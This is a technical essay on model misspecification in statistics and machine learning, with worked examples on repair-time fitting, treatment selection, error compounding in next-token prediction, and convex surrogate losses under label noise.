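The divergence penalises a model more for underestimating the probability of a rare event than for overestimating it. If an event happens 1% of the time and the model gives it a one-in-a-million chance, the divergence is 0.082. If the event has a one-in-a-million chance and the model gives it 1%, the divergence is 0.010. The divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an event that can happen, however rare.

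The repair firm can illustrate what the closest member gets right and wrong. Suppose that it fits its repair times, about 10 minutes for most jobs and about 110 for a tenth of them, with an exponential distribution, a standard model of waiting times in which longer times are steadily rarer. This family has one adjustable number, the rate λ, and the average log-likelihood is

log λ − λ × (average repair time)

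The likelihood is highest when λ is one divided by the average repair time, so the fitted distribution has the correct mean of 20 minutes, and nothing else about the data affects the fit. Under the fitted distribution, 5% of repairs take longer than 60 minutes, but in reality 10% do. The firm can safely use this model to budget its technicians' hours, but not to promise customers a maximum repair time.

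The usual margins of error also fail, because their formulas assume that the family is right. An exponential distribution with a mean of 20 also has a standard deviation of 20, but these repair times have a standard deviation of 30. After 900 repairs, the usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.3 minutes either side of the estimated average, but it contains the true average only about 81% of the time. The Stanford notes give a corrected formula that uses the spread of the data instead of the spread implied by the family. White also derived tests that can detect a wrong family.

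### A line fitted to a curve

Least squares is maximum likelihood under the assumption that outcomes vary around the prediction in a bell curve of fixed width. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such curves is proportional to the squared distance between their centres. When a model has inputs, training minimises the average of this divergence over the inputs in the data. If no member of the family is right for every input, the best fit depends on which inputs the data contains.

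If we fit a straight line by least squares to y = x² with no noise, the best slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x, and the line passes through the point where both are average. If the inputs are spread evenly over [−1, 1], the covariance is zero because the falling left half of the parabola cancels the rising right half, so the best line is flat at a height of 1/3. If they are spread evenly over [0, 1], the covariance is 1/4 − (1/2 × 1/3) = 1/12. The variance of x is also 1/12, so the slope is 1 and the intercept is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6.

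| Fitted line | Average squared error on [−1, 1] | Average squared error on [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| y = 1/3 (fitted on [−1, 1]) | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| y = x − 1/6 (fitted on [0, 1]) | 0.672 | 0.006 |

Each line is the best fit to its own data, and more data of the same kind wouldn't change either one. But one analyst would report that y does not depend on x, and the other that y rises by one for every unit of x. If the family had included quadratics, both would have found y = x². *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines a family as misspecified when its best fit depends on how the inputs are distributed.

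Hjort (1990) proved the corresponding result for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting probabilities, in *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect*. Hjort called the limit of the estimate the "least false" parameter value. If two laboratories fit the same incorrect model to the same phenomenon but sample different inputs, their estimates converge to different values. Estimation methods that all converge to the truth when the model family contains it may converge to different members of the family when it does not.

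If the line fitted on [0, 1] will be used on all of [−1, 1], its loss gap is 0.672 − 0.089 = 0.583. As in the repair example, a wider family would close the gap. Engineers who must keep the narrow family but know where they will use the model can choose where it errs. Hjort suggests giving more weight to cases in that region, which moves the unavoidable errors elsewhere.

### An accurate model that picks a worthless treatment

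A model can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about the one case that a decision depends on. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which a treatment can have any strength t from 0 to 1. Its benefit rises in a straight line to a peak just short of full strength, then drops to zero at full strength. An analyst has unlimited data from an experiment that assigned strengths at random, and fits a straight line through the origin, βt, to predict the benefit. The fitted line predicts the greatest benefit at full strength, where the true benefit is zero.

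If the peak is at t = 0.99, with a benefit of 100, least squares gives β = 100 × (1 + 0.99)/2 = 99.5. Over the 99% of the range up to the peak, the prediction is within 1.5 points of the truth, and the line explains 96% of the variation in benefit. But because the line keeps rising, the model predicts the highest benefit, 99.5, at full strength, where the actual benefit is zero.

The model's accuracy is an average over the strengths that the experiment assigned. Only 1% of those lie beyond the peak, but under the decision every patient would be given a strength in that 1%. The average is therefore a poor defence of such a prediction, though analysts often use it as one. The model is also stable, since every new sample of unlimited size would give the same line, but that line would make the same errors beyond the peak.

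Randomisation doesn't help either. It ensures that patients who received different strengths were otherwise alike, so the data show the true effect of each strength, but the straight line still can't fit that effect as it falls to zero.

Another safeguard is to split the sample, choosing the treatment with one half and evaluating it with a new model fitted to the other half. This works against the ordinary winner's curse, in which the option with the best estimate tends to be one whose estimate was lucky, because the second half doesn't share the first half's chance errors. In this example, however, the error comes from the shape of the model family rather than from chance, so the second half gives the same line and the same estimate of 99.5.

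A different training loss would not fix the decision. Any sloping line through the origin is highest at one end of the range, and the benefit is zero at both ends, so the whole regret of 100 comes from the family gap.

The analyst could discover the problem by looking at outcomes instead of predictions, because the patients who happened to receive nearly full strength did badly. Inverse probability weighting does this systematically. It evaluates a policy (a rule for choosing actions) using only the cases whose actual treatment matched the policy's choice, and gives more weight to cases whose treatment was less likely. With known treatment probabilities and separate data for evaluation, the estimate is unbiased whether or not any model is right. But it can be very imprecise when there are many possible treatments and few cases match, so analysts often use a model instead.

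This practice is widespread. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that reported a gain from their proposed policy. Of these, 53 calculated the gain from a model's predictions, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the policy. Twenty-five cited the model's accuracy to support their estimates.

The example depends on an artificially sharp drop, since few real treatments go from excellent to useless over 1% of their range. Bastani and colleagues accept this, but argue that real problems have many inputs and therefore many sparsely sampled regions where a model can overestimate outcomes. They tested the idea on a simulated programme that assigns refugees to cities to raise employment, designed so that no assignment could beat a random one. A published evaluation method still produced estimated gains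 of around 60%. Studies of the real problem had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method can produce estimates this large when there is no gain, but not that the gains reported in the real studies were false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the original teams developed estimates that do not rely on a model, to establish the gains rigorously.

### When the model's decisions choose its data

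In the examples so far, the inputs did not depend on the model. But many systems learn from the results of their own decisions, so the closest member of the family can change as they act. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) classifies what can happen when such a system has two actions and two theories. For example, a firm might choose between a high and a low price and have two theories of its average daily revenue, both of which may be wrong.

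| | High price | Low price |
|---|---|---|
| Theory A predicts | 10 | 6 |
| Theory B predicts | 5 | 9 |

The firm uses Thompson sampling. Each day it picks a theory at random, with probability equal to its current confidence in that theory, and charges the price that is best under it. It then updates its confidence using the day's revenue, assuming that revenue is equally variable at either price.

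Suppose the true average revenue is 8 at the high price and 8.5 at the low price. Revenue at the high price is closer to theory A's prediction, and revenue at the low price is closer to theory B's. Each theory therefore gains support whenever the firm acts on it. The firm eventually settles on one price for good, and by chance it may settle on the high price, which earns less.

If the true averages are 6 and 7 instead, revenue at the high price supports theory B, which recommends the low price, and revenue at the low price supports theory A, which recommends the high one. The firm therefore switches between the two prices forever. In both cases its total regret can grow in proportion to time, whereas Thompson sampling is known to perform well when one of the theories is true.

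### Next-token prediction and the length of a text

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the tokens before it. A small error can lead a model into unfamiliar text, where it makes further errors. Imitation learning, in which a model learns to act by copying an expert, has the same problem. For example, a car trained to copy human drivers can gradually drift off the road. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied how far a wrong model family can explain these compounding errors.

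Language models are trained to minimise log loss on each token. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the token log losses add up to the log loss of the whole text. Minimising them therefore means finding the member of the model family with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of texts.

Rohatgi and colleagues judge the result by Hellinger distance instead. If p and q are the true and modelled probabilities of a text, the squared Hellinger distance is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all possible texts. It is 0 when the two distributions match and 2 when they have no texts in common. For any quality score from 0 to 1, the average for the model's texts is lower than the average for texts from the true distribution by at most the Hellinger distance. The Hellinger distance also stays small when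 a model assigns zero probability to a very rare text, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite.

They then ask how well a training method does compared with the best member of the family:

squared distance of trained model ≤ C × squared distance of best member + sampling error

The sampling error shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows. C is the approximation factor. If C were 1, the method would do as well as the best model in the family, given unlimited data.

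When the family contains the truth, the best member has a distance of zero and only the sampling error remains. Rohatgi and colleagues cite an earlier result for log loss in this case. With N models in the family and n training texts, the squared distance is at most 2 log(N/δ)/n, except with probability δ. For a million models, 10,000 texts and a δ of 1%, the bound is 0.0037, which corresponds to a quality loss of at most 0.06. The bound does not depend on the length of the texts, H, so it is the same for ten tokens and ten thousand, provided the number of models does not grow with H.

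This guarantee no longer holds when the family leaves out the truth. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which the best member is within a squared distance of ε² of the truth, but the squared distance of the member that training selects grows like ε²H until it levels off near the maximum.

A version of their construction with round numbers shows how this happens. Every prompt has a single correct answer of H tokens. One prompt in 10,000 is of a rare kind, 20% are of a tricky kind, and the others are easy. The family contains only two models:

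- Model A is perfect except on rare prompts, where it gives each correct token a probability of 10%.
- Model B is perfect except on tricky prompts, where it gets the first token wrong 20% of the time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per 10,000 prompts | 1 | 400 |
| Average log loss, answers of 100 tokens | 0.023 | 0.045 |
| Average log loss, answers of 1,000 tokens | 0.230 | 0.045 |

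Model A has a log loss of 2.3 per token on a rare prompt, so its average over all prompts is 0.00023 × H, where H is the answer length in tokens. Model B has a log loss of 0.22 on each tricky prompt, however long the answer is. Once answers reach 194 tokens, Model B has the lower average log loss, although it gives 400 times as many wrong answers. For a user who needs correct answers, a wrong answer from Model A on a rare prompt is a single failure, but the log loss penalises it once for every token.

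In the original construction, the share of tricky prompts rises in proportion to H, so the selected model's errors do too. More data would not help, because this is a loss gap, meaning that the family contains the better model but minimising log loss does not select it. The same outcome would occur even for short answers if Model A's probabilities on rare prompts were small enough, so C has no upper bound without a limit on how small a model's probabilities can be.

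### The barrier for token-by-token losses

Other token-by-token losses can reduce the problem. When engineers train a small model to copy a large one, they have access to the large model's probabilities. Rohatgi and colleagues propose mixing a little of the large model's probability into the small model's probability before taking the logarithm, which limits the penalty for any one token. The approximation factor then no longer depends on how low the small model's probabilities are, but it still grows roughly in proportion to the sequence length, H.

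They also prove that for some model families, every token-by-token loss fails. In their example, the correct answer to every prompt is the same secret string of H binary digits, and each prompt is itself a random string of H binary digits. The model has a separate component for each position, and each component stores a guess at the entire secret string. A component writes its guess's digit for that position unless the prompt equals the guess or the digits written so far contradict the guess. In either of those cases, it writes a junk symbol.

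The best model holds the correct string at every position and fails on one prompt out of 2^H. A method that trains the components in order, however, must choose each guess using only the digits up to that position. About half the time, the next digit contradicts the current guess and the method must switch to a new one. Each new guess adds another prompt on which the model fails, so it ends up with about H/2 times as many failures as the best model. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can keep this ratio from growing in proportion to H.

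This barrier matters less in practice than it might seem. With 20 digits, the method fails on roughly ten prompts in a million instead of one in a million, and few users would notice. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that the best model's error in their proof is exponentially small, and leave finding a stronger example as an open problem. The proof also gives the model separate parameters for each position, whereas language models share most of their parameters across positions. The example of Models A and B has neither weakness, but it applies to log loss, not to every token-by-token loss.

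### The cost of scoring whole texts

The ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, avoids this growth by comparing models on whole texts. For each training text, let r be the probability under one model divided by the probability under a rival. The first model's penalty is

(1 − √r) / (1 + √r)

which always lies between −1 and 1. The method chooses the model whose average penalty against its toughest rival is lowest. For answers of 1,000 tokens in the example above, Model A's penalty against Model B is almost 1 on rare prompts and −0.056 on tricky ones. The average over all prompts is about −0.011, so the method correctly chooses Model A. A rare failure can add no more than 1 to the total, however many tokens it affects.

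With this method, C stays below a fixed constant for texts of any length. The computation is impractical for large families because the method must search for the best model and its toughest rival together, and the penalty does not split into a sum over tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues investigated whether a faster method could do as well for a simple family that computes each token's probability from a weighted sum of fixed features. Minimising log loss is easy for this family, but they proved that no efficient algorithm can keep C constant, or even limit it to growing much more slowly than every power of H.

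That proof relies on an assumption from cryptography that learning parities with noise takes nearly exponential time. In this problem, a learner receives strings of bits, each labelled by whether the bits at the same hidden positions have an odd or even sum. The learner must find those positions even though some labels are wrong. The proof does not rule out an efficient algorithm whose factor grows like the square root of H. For texts made of only two kinds of token, Rohatgi and colleagues also describe a method that learns the text in blocks of K tokens. It reduces the factor to about H/K, but the time and data it needs rise steeply with K.

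These results all concern worst cases. They show that a wrong family can make errors grow with length, but not how much it contributes to the errors of any actual language model. They are also of little use for families that are far from the truth. If the factor is 1,000, a squared distance of only 0.002 for the best member gives a bound of 2, which every model satisfies. Rohatgi and colleagues themselves question whether this way of measuring misspecification is meaningful for pretraining. In imitation learning, engineers have reduced the drift to some extent by letting the learner consult the expert during training. The barrier applies to some of these interactive methods, but it is unknown whether others can avoid it.

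### "All models are wrong"

The statistician George Box wrote that "all models are wrong, but some are useful". If every model family leaves out the truth, misspecification alone is hardly a reason to reject a model. *Assessing Estimation Uncertainty under Model Misspecification* (2023) similarly argues that most statistical inference is in effect about the closest member of the family rather than a true value.

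Even the closest member of the model family is useful only if it preserves what the task needs. The exponential model of repair times, for example, preserved the average but not the tail. According to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), whether an estimate of an effect remains valid despite a mistake elsewhere in the model depends on how the effect enters the model and which averages or symmetries the model preserves.

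Hjort shows that a fitted logistic regression satisfies a set of equations even when the model family is wrong. These equations imply that its predicted probabilities add up to the correct number of cases over the whole population and within each group that has its own yes-or-no input. Suppose a clinic's patients are split equally among the four combinations of smoking and high blood pressure, and its model has one input for each factor. The model assumes that smoking multiplies the odds of disease by the same amount whether or not a patient has high blood pressure.

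| Patients | True risk | Fitted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 10% | 4% |
| Smoking only | 10% | 16% |
| High blood pressure only | 10% | 16% |
| Both factors | 50% | 44% |

The average fitted risk is correct both for all patients (20%) and for smokers (30%), so a manager can use the model to estimate how many patients will fall ill. But a doctor who used it to treat everyone with a risk above 15% would treat half of all patients unnecessarily. Adding one input that indicates whether a patient has both factors would make all four fitted risks correct.

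### What larger networks cure

A larger network is a natural remedy when the model family is too small. A sufficiently flexible network would learn the parabola wherever its inputs fall, whichever of the two sets it trained on. With unlimited data, it would also learn that the treatment stops working at full strength. If a language model's family is large enough to contain the true distribution of texts, log loss has a guarantee that doesn't worsen as the texts get longer.

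But larger families need more data. In that guarantee, the number of texts needed grows with log N. Doubling the number of adjustable parameters, each stored with the same precision, roughly doubles log N and so the number of texts needed for the same bound. A large network also can't learn about inputs missing from its data. If it trains only on inputs between 0 and 1, it can match the parabola there and still predict almost anything at −1.

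Engineers usually regularise flexible models, adding penalties or limits that stop the model from memorising noise. Regularisation tends to pull predictions towards zero where data are scarce, which can lead to bad decisions even when the model family contains the right answer. Bastani and colleagues give a second example in which this happens although the model is accurate, the treatments are random and the analyst splits the sample. The error is part of the training gap, so more data can reduce it, but it can be large for the amount of data a project has.

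A larger model cannot make up for missing information either. If a human driver reacts to something that a car's cameras do not capture, no network that relies on those cameras can fully reproduce the driver's behaviour. Sometimes engineers want a small model, for example to imitate a large one with less compute, and must accept a family that leaves out the large model.

A larger network also does not change the ideal answer under each loss, so the repair firm would still quote an average when it needs a quantile.

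## Stand-in losses, and which part of the method is at fault

People usually judge a classifier by its error rate, but engineers usually train it to minimise a surrogate loss instead, because that is easier to optimise. They rely on theorems linking a low surrogate loss to a low error rate. The best-known theorem assumes an unrestricted model family. With a restricted family, a few wrong labels can make the classifier that minimises the surrogate loss no more accurate than a coin toss. Researchers disagree about whether to blame the loss, the algorithm or the model family.

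### Why engineers avoid the error count

Suppose every case has a label of +1 or −1. The classifier gives each case a score, and the sign of the score is the classifier's answer. The margin is the score times the label. It is positive when the answer is right, and among right answers it is larger when the classifier is more confident.

The error count depends only on the signs of the margins, so a tiny change in the weights almost never alters it. Its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent can't use it to improve the weights. Other kinds of search are also slow in general. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund, 2014) points out that when no linear classifier gets every training example right, finding the one with the fewest errors is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time.

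Engineers therefore replace the loss that jumps when a prediction goes from right to wrong with a convex curve, one that never bends downwards. For a linear classifier, every local minimum of the average convex loss is also a global minimum, so gradient descent cannot get trapped in a worse one.

| Loss | Used in | Margin −2 | Margin 0 | Margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | Counting errors | 1 | 1 | 0 |
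| Logistic, ln(1 + e^−m) | Logistic regression, LogitBoost | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Exponential, e^−m | AdaBoost | 7.39 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Hinge, the larger of 1 − m and 0 | Support vector machines | 3 | 1 | 0 |

All three surrogates penalise a confident mistake more than a hesitant one. Convexity makes this unavoidable, because a convex curve that slopes down at zero is at least as steep everywhere to the left of zero. One mislabelled case with a high score can therefore add more to the total loss than several mistakes near the boundary.

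### A guarantee for unrestricted families

In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) showed when minimising a surrogate loss also minimises classification errors. Their condition concerns cases that all look alike and are positive with probability p. A loss is classification-calibrated if, for every p other than one half, restricting the score to zero or the wrong sign raises the lowest achievable average loss. A convex loss has this property exactly when it is differentiable at a margin of zero and its slope there is negative.

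The three surrogates in the table all pass. For logistic loss (log loss written in terms of a score), the best score is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is positive exactly when p is above one half.

A convex, decreasing curve can still fail if it has a kink at zero. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of e^(−2m) for margins m up to zero and e^(−m) above it. Suppose that 60% of cases are positive and the score is zero. Raising the score slightly reduces the loss from positive cases by 0.6 per unit of score, but increases the loss from negative cases by 0.8 (0.4 × 2). Lowering it slightly reduces the loss from negative cases by 0.4 per unit, but increases the loss from positive cases by 1.2 (0.6 × 2). The best score is therefore zero, and it remains zero for any probability p of a positive label between one third and two thirds, so you can't tell from the score which label is more likely.

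For a calibrated loss, their theorem gives

ψ(excess error rate) ≤ excess surrogate risk

where "excess" means the amount above the best that any function could achieve, and ψ is an increasing function that depends on the loss. For hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, so an excess risk of 0.01 allows at most one extra error per hundred cases. For exponential loss, ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²), and the same excess allows up to 14. In both cases, as the surrogate risk approaches its minimum, so does the error rate.

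Bartlett and colleagues isolate the effect of the surrogate by assuming that the family contains all measurable functions, which in practice means any function. The inequality holds for every classifier, including linear ones. But the best member of a restricted family may have a surrogate risk well above the minimum over all functions, and the theorem then allows a high error rate however long training continues.

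### Guarantees for restricted families

Later work requires H-consistency, where H is the model family. A surrogate is H-consistent if minimising its risk within H also minimises the error rate within H. In other words, the loss gap is zero when the task loss is the error rate.

H-consistency describes only what happens in the limit, and real training stops short of it. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, develops bounds that also cover models near the minimum. They have the form

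excess error rate within H + gap for errors ≤ Γ(excess surrogate risk within H + gap for the surrogate)

where Γ is an increasing function. Each gap, called a minimizability gap, is the lowest risk of any single member of the family minus the average loss if a different member could handle each input. It is zero when one member is best for every input at once.

Zhong proves that for smooth surrogates, such as logistic loss, Γ grows like a square root near zero. If the minimizability gaps are zero, reducing the excess surrogate risk by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the bound on errors by a factor of only about 10. If the surrogate's gap is large, the bound may be very weak, and more training does not reduce the gap, which depends only on the population, the loss and the family.

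One of Zhong's negative results concerns classifiers that must be right even after an adversary slightly alters the input. Under mild assumptions about the family, a standard type of convex loss has no non-trivial bound in that setting.

### A counterexample with four points

*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) shows how badly a convex surrogate can fail with a linear family. Its data set has four points, all labelled positive: (1, 0), two copies of (γ, −γ), and (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small positive number. The classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds the results, with no constant term. With weights (1, 0), it classifies all four points correctly.

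Now suppose that noise flips each label with probability 10%, data are unlimited, and γ is 0.01. The weights with the lowest average logistic loss are about (2.32, 18.78).

| Point | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (2.32, 18.78) | Predicted chance of a positive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 2.32 | 91% |
| (0.01, −0.01), two copies | 0.01 | −0.16 | 46% |
| (0.01, 0.05) | 0.01 | 0.96 | 72% |

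The last column refers to the fitted weights. They put both copies of (0.01, −0.01) on the wrong side, so the classifier's accuracy on the clean labels is 50%. The average loss is 0.568 at these weights and 0.620 at (1, 0), so the optimiser has not failed. Any weights that classify all four points correctly have a loss of at least about 0.588.

Without noise, multiplying the weights (1, 0) by a large enough number would give every point a high score and bring the loss as close to zero as desired. With noise, too high a score at the far point (1, 0) increases the loss, because a tenth of its labels are negative. The ideal score there is ln 9, or 2.20, which corresponds to a 90% chance of a positive label. This keeps the first weight near 2.3, where it adds only 0.023 to the scores of the other three points. The first weight alone would therefore give each of them a predicted 50.6% chance of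 a positive label, when the true chance is 90%.

Training can raise those predictions further only through the second weight. Increasing that weight by 1 raises the score of (0.01, 0.05) by 0.05 and lowers the scores of the two copies by 0.01 each. While all three scores are near zero, a unit of score is worth about the same at each point, so the gain of 0.05 outweighs the total loss of 0.02. The second weight keeps growing until the effects balance:

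5 × (0.9 − 0.724) = 2 × (0.9 − 0.459) = 0.88

Here the predicted chance is 0.724 at (0.01, 0.05) and 0.459 at the two copies. By this stage the copies are on the wrong side of the boundary.

Counting errors still identifies the right classifier despite the noise. On the noisy labels, the weights (1, 0) are wrong 10% of the time and the fitted weights are wrong 50% of the time.

The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues still holds. If each point could have its own score, the lowest possible average loss would be 0.325, so the fitted classifier has an excess surrogate risk of 0.243. For logistic loss, the theorem then allows an excess error rate of up to 0.67 on the noisy labels, and the actual excess is 0.40. The whole 0.243 is also the minimizability gap of the linear family, because a linear classifier can give any single point its ideal score, but no linear classifier can give every point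 its ideal score at once.

The failure occurs only if the three near points are close enough to the boundary. With logistic loss and 10% noise, the fitted classifier classifies all four points correctly once γ exceeds about 0.057. But Long and Servedio prove that for every noise rate between 0 and 50% and every loss in a broad class, some γ produces the failure. The losses in this class are convex and smooth, never increase with the margin, have a negative slope at zero margin, and approach zero as the margin grows.

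Adding a constant term would fix this data set, because a constant score of 2.20 would be exactly right for every point, but it would not fix the general problem. If we add a mirror image of each point with the opposite label, so that (−1, 0) is negative, for example, the best constant is zero by symmetry and the fitted weights are the same as before.

### Boosting and its usual safeguards

Long and Servedio studied boosting, which builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple rules, adding or adjusting one rule at a time to reduce a loss. AdaBoost uses exponential loss and LogitBoost uses logistic loss. In the four-point example, the two coordinates act as the simple rules.

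Stopping early, a common defence against noise, does not help here. Long and Servedio rotate the points so that the harmful minimum lies along one coordinate axis, and the booster reaches it in the first round. Limiting the total size of the weights in advance also fails, though the proof uses different points. One positive example is at (2γ, −γ) and another, with slightly less weight in the data, is at (−γ, 2γ). When γ is small enough, the booster puts all the weight it is allowed on the first coordinate and misclassifies the second example.

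They also ran an experiment with 21 yes-or-no features to check whether the failure depended on rules that give fractional scores. A simple majority vote of the features classified every clean example correctly. After they flipped 10% of the labels, the average training error over 100 data sets was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost. MadaBoost's loss penalises confident mistakes less than AdaBoost's does.

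### The case against the linear family

Many researchers concluded from this work that convex losses, or boosting itself, cannot handle noisy labels. Cheamanunkul and colleagues wrote that random label noise can "always" fool algorithms that minimise convex potential functions. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, compiled dozens of citations of the work and found that they usually did not mention the model family. But Long and Servedio themselves had noted that the failure relied on the limits of linear scores, and that boosters which build branching programs, a relative of decision trees, can tolerate this noise.

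The original theorem showed that the common symmetric proper losses, such as log loss, can fail even though their ideal answer is the true probabilities, here the 90% chance at every point. Mansour and colleagues began by extending this result to proper losses that treat the two labels differently, replacing the 5 in (γ, 5γ) with a number chosen to suit the loss. With enough noise, some of these asymmetric losses produce a classifier worse than a coin toss.

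They then kept the losses and changed the family of classifiers. Their algorithm, ModaBoost, uses the same boosting scheme but can apply each new rule to only part of the input space. It produces a linear classifier if every rule applies everywhere, and a decision tree if each rule applies to one leaf. They tested four proper losses on the noisy four-point data. Linear classifiers fell to 50% accuracy when γ was small, while decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers recovered the correct probabilities at every noise level tested.

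This happens because the same two weights determine both where a linear classifier's boundary lies and how confident it is on each side. It cannot be 90% confident both at (1, 0) and at a point a hundred times closer to the boundary. A tree can, because its confidence doesn't have to grow with distance.

This is good evidence that convex losses and boosting can work on these data, but it is a very easy test for a tree. All four points are positive, so a tree with no splits correctly gives 90% everywhere. With the mirror images added, the tree would need one split, on the sign of the first coordinate.

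Mansour and colleagues also do not address how well the classifiers would do on new cases, since the training data cover every possible input. This favours rich families of classifiers. The nearest-neighbour classifier succeeds because many examples share each location and the correct labels outnumber the flipped ones. If every example had its own location, a classifier that copied the label of the nearest example would reproduce every flipped label.

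The 2022 paper blames the linear family in this example, but adds that blaming the family alone would also go too far, and that the deeper problem is how people parameterise losses, algorithms and models. The abstract of the published version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2023), is blunter: "Losses or algorithms are neither to blame."

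### Keeping the family and changing the loss

That verdict is hard to defend, because a different loss can also prevent the failure. Cheamanunkul and colleagues tested BrownBoost and RobustBoost, which use non-convex losses. These level off for very negative margins, so the algorithm can in effect stop fitting an example that it keeps getting wrong. The classifiers are still weighted votes, as in AdaBoost.

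On data modelled on Long and Servedio's 21-feature experiment, they measured errors against the true labels of new examples:

| Labels flipped | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| 20% | 23% | 23% | 3% | 5% |
| 30% | 24% | 24% | 9% | 12% |

However, both algorithms need a target for the share of examples to give up on, and a poor choice can ruin the result. With 10% of labels flipped and a target of 8%, both had a 40% training error against the true labels. Raising the target to 12% cut the error to 14% for BrownBoost and zero for RobustBoost. Since engineers seldom know the noise rate, Cheamanunkul and colleagues start the target at zero and raise it whenever progress stalls, which is how they obtained the results in the table. Non-convex losses also lack the guarantee that any local minimum is global.

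A convex loss can work too, if it can fall below zero. The "unhinged" loss, which van Rooyen and colleagues proposed in 2015, is 1 − m, where m is the margin. Flipping 10% of labels multiplies every classifier's average margin by 0.8, so the ranking of classifiers does not change. Increasing the weights can lower this loss indefinitely, so training has to limit the length of the weight vector. The best weight vector then points towards the average of the examples, with the negative examples multiplied by −1.

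For the four points with γ at 0.01, that direction is (1.03, 0.03), which gives every point a positive score. A classifier from the same linear family therefore reaches 100% accuracy on the data where logistic loss failed.

But the unhinged loss can also fail. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) shows this with another set of positive points, this time without noise. A quarter of the data lies at (1, 0), a quarter at (γ, √(1 − γ²)) and half at (γ, −2γ). With γ at 0.01, the best weights under this loss point in the direction (0.2575, 0.2400), which gives the last group a score of about −0.002. Half the data is therefore misclassified, although the weights (1, 0) again classify everything correctly. This happens because the unhinged loss rewards a larger margin on an example that is already right as much as it rewards correcting a mistake. Logistic loss leads to a correct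 classifier on these data because its reward for a larger margin shrinks once an example is safely right.

| Accuracy on clean labels | Original four points, 10% of labels flipped | Points from the 2021 paper, no labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss, linear family | 50% | 100% |
| Unhinged loss, linear family | 100% | 50% |
| Either loss, a separate score for each point | 100% | 100% |

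Neither loss is better on both data sets, and the richer family removes the difference between the two losses. These are constructed examples, and Long and Servedio note that the unhinged loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

If the task loss is the error rate on clean labels, logistic loss has a loss gap of 0.5 on the four points, while the family gap is zero because the family contains a perfect classifier. These two parts of the regret suggest that the loss is at fault, but they do not settle the dispute. The loss gap compares two members of the same family, so it cannot show whether a wider family would also have solved the problem, as one did in the repair example.

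The algorithm is the hardest part to blame, because the failure occurs even when an ideal optimiser finds the exact minimum. The loss, the model family and the label noise are jointly at fault, since changing any one of them can restore full accuracy. The task matters too, because the weights (2.32, 18.78) are the right answer for a user who needs the linear model with the lowest log loss on the recorded labels, including the flipped ones. Logistic loss, like squared error in the repair example, is wrong only for a particular combination of family, data distribution and task.

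Which part to change depends partly on whether the project has enough data for a richer family of models. Mansour and colleagues accept that an engineer who wants a linear classifier for its simplicity may have to give up a proper or convex loss. Zhong describes a compromise by Zhang and Agarwal (2020), who train with a richer family of piecewise linear scores, designed so that minimising the surrogate still leads to the best linear classifier.

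## Whether to train on the real cost of errors

If a loss is wrong because it ignores what errors cost, the obvious remedy is to put those costs into the loss. A hospital that considers a missed case of pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm would multiply the loss on every pneumonia case by 99. The argument for doing this has three premises:

- The user knows what each kind of error costs.
- The member of the model family with the lowest cost-weighted loss is also the one that costs the user least, so the loss gap is zero.
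- Training on the weighted loss leaves no larger a training gap than training on a standard loss would.

*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) states the idea that if the evaluation weights errors by cost, aligning the training loss with the evaluation should improve performance.

Users often don't know their costs precisely, and even when they do, the weights in a loss may not match those costs. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) weights each training example by 1 + λc, where c is the cost of a navigation failure and λ is a number the engineer chooses. With λ at 0.5, a failure that costs 10 gets a weight of 6 and one that costs 1 gets a weight of 1.5. Training gives the first failure four times the weight of the second, although it costs ten times as much. Engineers also use weights to compensate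 for rare classes, and a weight chosen for that reason is a poor guide to how much harm an error causes.

The premise that the loss gap is zero is also doubtful, because a weighted log loss is still a surrogate for the cost of the final decisions. As with the four noisy points, a model from a restricted family can have a low surrogate loss and still make poor decisions. But the best evidence against the remedy concerns the training gap.

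### Applying the costs after training

The alternative is to train on log loss, which is a proper scoring rule, and apply the costs afterwards. Suppose the model gives a patient a probability q of pneumonia. Calling the patient healthy has an expected cost of 99q, and diagnosing pneumonia has an expected cost of 1 − q, so the hospital should diagnose pneumonia whenever q is above 1%.

With several classes, the engineer can reweight the predicted probabilities. If class y has weight w(y) and predicted probability q(y), then

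reweighted probability of y = w(y) × q(y) / (sum of w × q over all classes)

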